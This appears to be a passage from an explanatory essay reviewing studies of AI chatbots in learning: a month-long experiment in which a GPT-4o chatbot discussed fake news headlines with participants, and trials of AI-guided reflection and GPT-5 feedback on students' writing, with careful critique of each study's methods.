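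### A month of discussing fake news

Few experiments have followed people for several weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed data from the 67 who finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

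The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, tried to change the minds of people who were wrong and reinforced the judgement of people who were right. The researchers had already removed the items it misclassified, so it had almost no chance to mislead anyone. With its help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

After each conversation, people judged new items alone, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Accuracy on real items barely changed, so the decline came almost entirely from people mistaking fake items for real ones. If people had only become more willing to believe the news, they should also have become more accurate on real items.

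But Rani and colleagues had no group that judged the news for a month without a chatbot. People may have become tired or bored, or the fake items in later sessions may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month, a drop that could be due to chance. If the conversations had steadily reduced people's skill, this accuracy should have fallen clearly as well. The study gives good reason to doubt that the chatbot taught people to spot fake news, but much weaker reason to think it made them worse at it.

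People's own impressions were often more favourable. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as moving from scepticism about the chatbot to confidence in it. One of them said in the first session that the chatbot had taught them nothing, but in the last session that it had taught them the habit of comparing several credible sources.

MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports the researchers' view that the way an AI interacts with people determines whether it acts "as a coach, versus as a crutch". The study gave everyone the same persuasive chatbot, rather than giving some people one that told them things and others one that asked questions. Afterwards, a language model sorted the conversations by the tactics the chatbot had used, and Rani and colleagues correlated each tactic with accuracy on fake items.

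When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, not statistically significant) and better alone afterwards (0.29). This would fit with questions slowing people down but teaching them something. However, the printed counts imply that only 8 of the 48 cases lacked guiding questions, so a few unusual cases could have produced the result. Testing 21 tactics against three measures of accuracy would also produce about three significant correlations by chance.

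The direction of causation is also uncertain. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from questions in earlier sessions. But the chatbot responded differently to right and wrong answers, so people already good at spotting fakes would have had different conversations with it. This could also explain why, according to MIT Media Lab, people tended to do worse alone if the chatbot had given away the answer immediately.

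People tended to do worse on their own after the chatbot had asked them how confident they were (−0.42). That also may not be cause and effect, but it weakens the case that reflective questions help in general.

### Reflection tested without the AI weeks later

Longer studies do not always measure skill. In *ReflectEd*, Sakib, Tarin and colleagues (2026) asked ten pairs of students to reflect during a week of designing posters. All of the students answered prompts about their progress, and half also did an activity on the sixth day about what they would do differently. The half with the extra activity completed 80% of their assigned reflections, compared with 97% in the other half, and reported feeling somewhat better prepared for their final meeting. Sakib and colleagues measured how students engaged with the prompts and what they said about them. They did not assess the posters, and they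 acknowledge that their findings do not directly show learning gains.

*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) studied a tool that helped students plan and write reflections on their learning, then tested the students later without it. The average score for depth of reflection rose from 0.29 to 0.45 with an AI version of the tool, and from 0.28 to 0.47 with a version that gave fixed, non-AI support. On the later test, the averages fell to 0.30 and 0.33, respectively. The students had written deeper reflections because the tool led them through the steps, and they lost most of that improvement without it.

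A trial in an undergraduate computing course had a better result. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) reports that students who reflected after a lesson, with questions from a version of GPT-3, did better on a test two weeks later than students who did not. *Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models* (2024), which appears to come from the same research, also compared this kind of reflection with a questionnaire and with rereading the main slides. The AI only guided students' thinking about what a lecturer had taught them and gave them no recommendation to accept or reject.

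The closest test of reflection combined with AI advice is by Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*. It covered 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. Ates randomly assigned 48 whole course sections to four kinds of feedback on written scientific arguments:

| Group | What students did between the first draft and the revision |
| --- | --- |
| Peer feedback | Read comments from two other students |
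| Direct AI feedback | Read comments from GPT-5 |
| Reflective AI feedback | Assessed their own draft against set criteria, then read comments from GPT-5 |
| Hybrid | Assessed their own draft, read comments from two students and GPT-5, then explained which suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected |

Students went through this three times between the third and eighth weeks of the course. In the tenth week, they wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without the AI or the internet. Both groups that had assessed their own drafts did better on this task than the group that had gone straight to the AI's comments.

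The comparison between reflective and direct feedback is the more useful one, because the hybrid group also had comments from other students. It suggests that judging one's own work before seeing the AI's opinion can build a skill that lasts at least a couple of weeks. This result is more encouraging than that of the Python experiment, but the students in Ates's trial had days to revise each draft, and reflection did not replace any of their practice. They may also have spent longer on their work, and Ates says that time and workload could account for some of the advantage.

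Ates reports that better use of feedback partly explains the benefit, but the measure of use may have favoured the groups that reflected. Coders gave credit when a revision addressed a point from any feedback the student had. For students in the reflective group, that feedback included their own assessment, so their revisions had more points to match than those of students who had only the AI's comments.

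The final task also measured how well students built their own arguments, used relevant evidence and considered other explanations. Practising these parts of critical thinking might help someone notice more quickly when a chatbot's conclusion goes beyond its evidence, but Ates did not test that. The AI in the trial commented on students' drafts but could not rewrite them, and the researchers planted no errors in its comments for students to catch.
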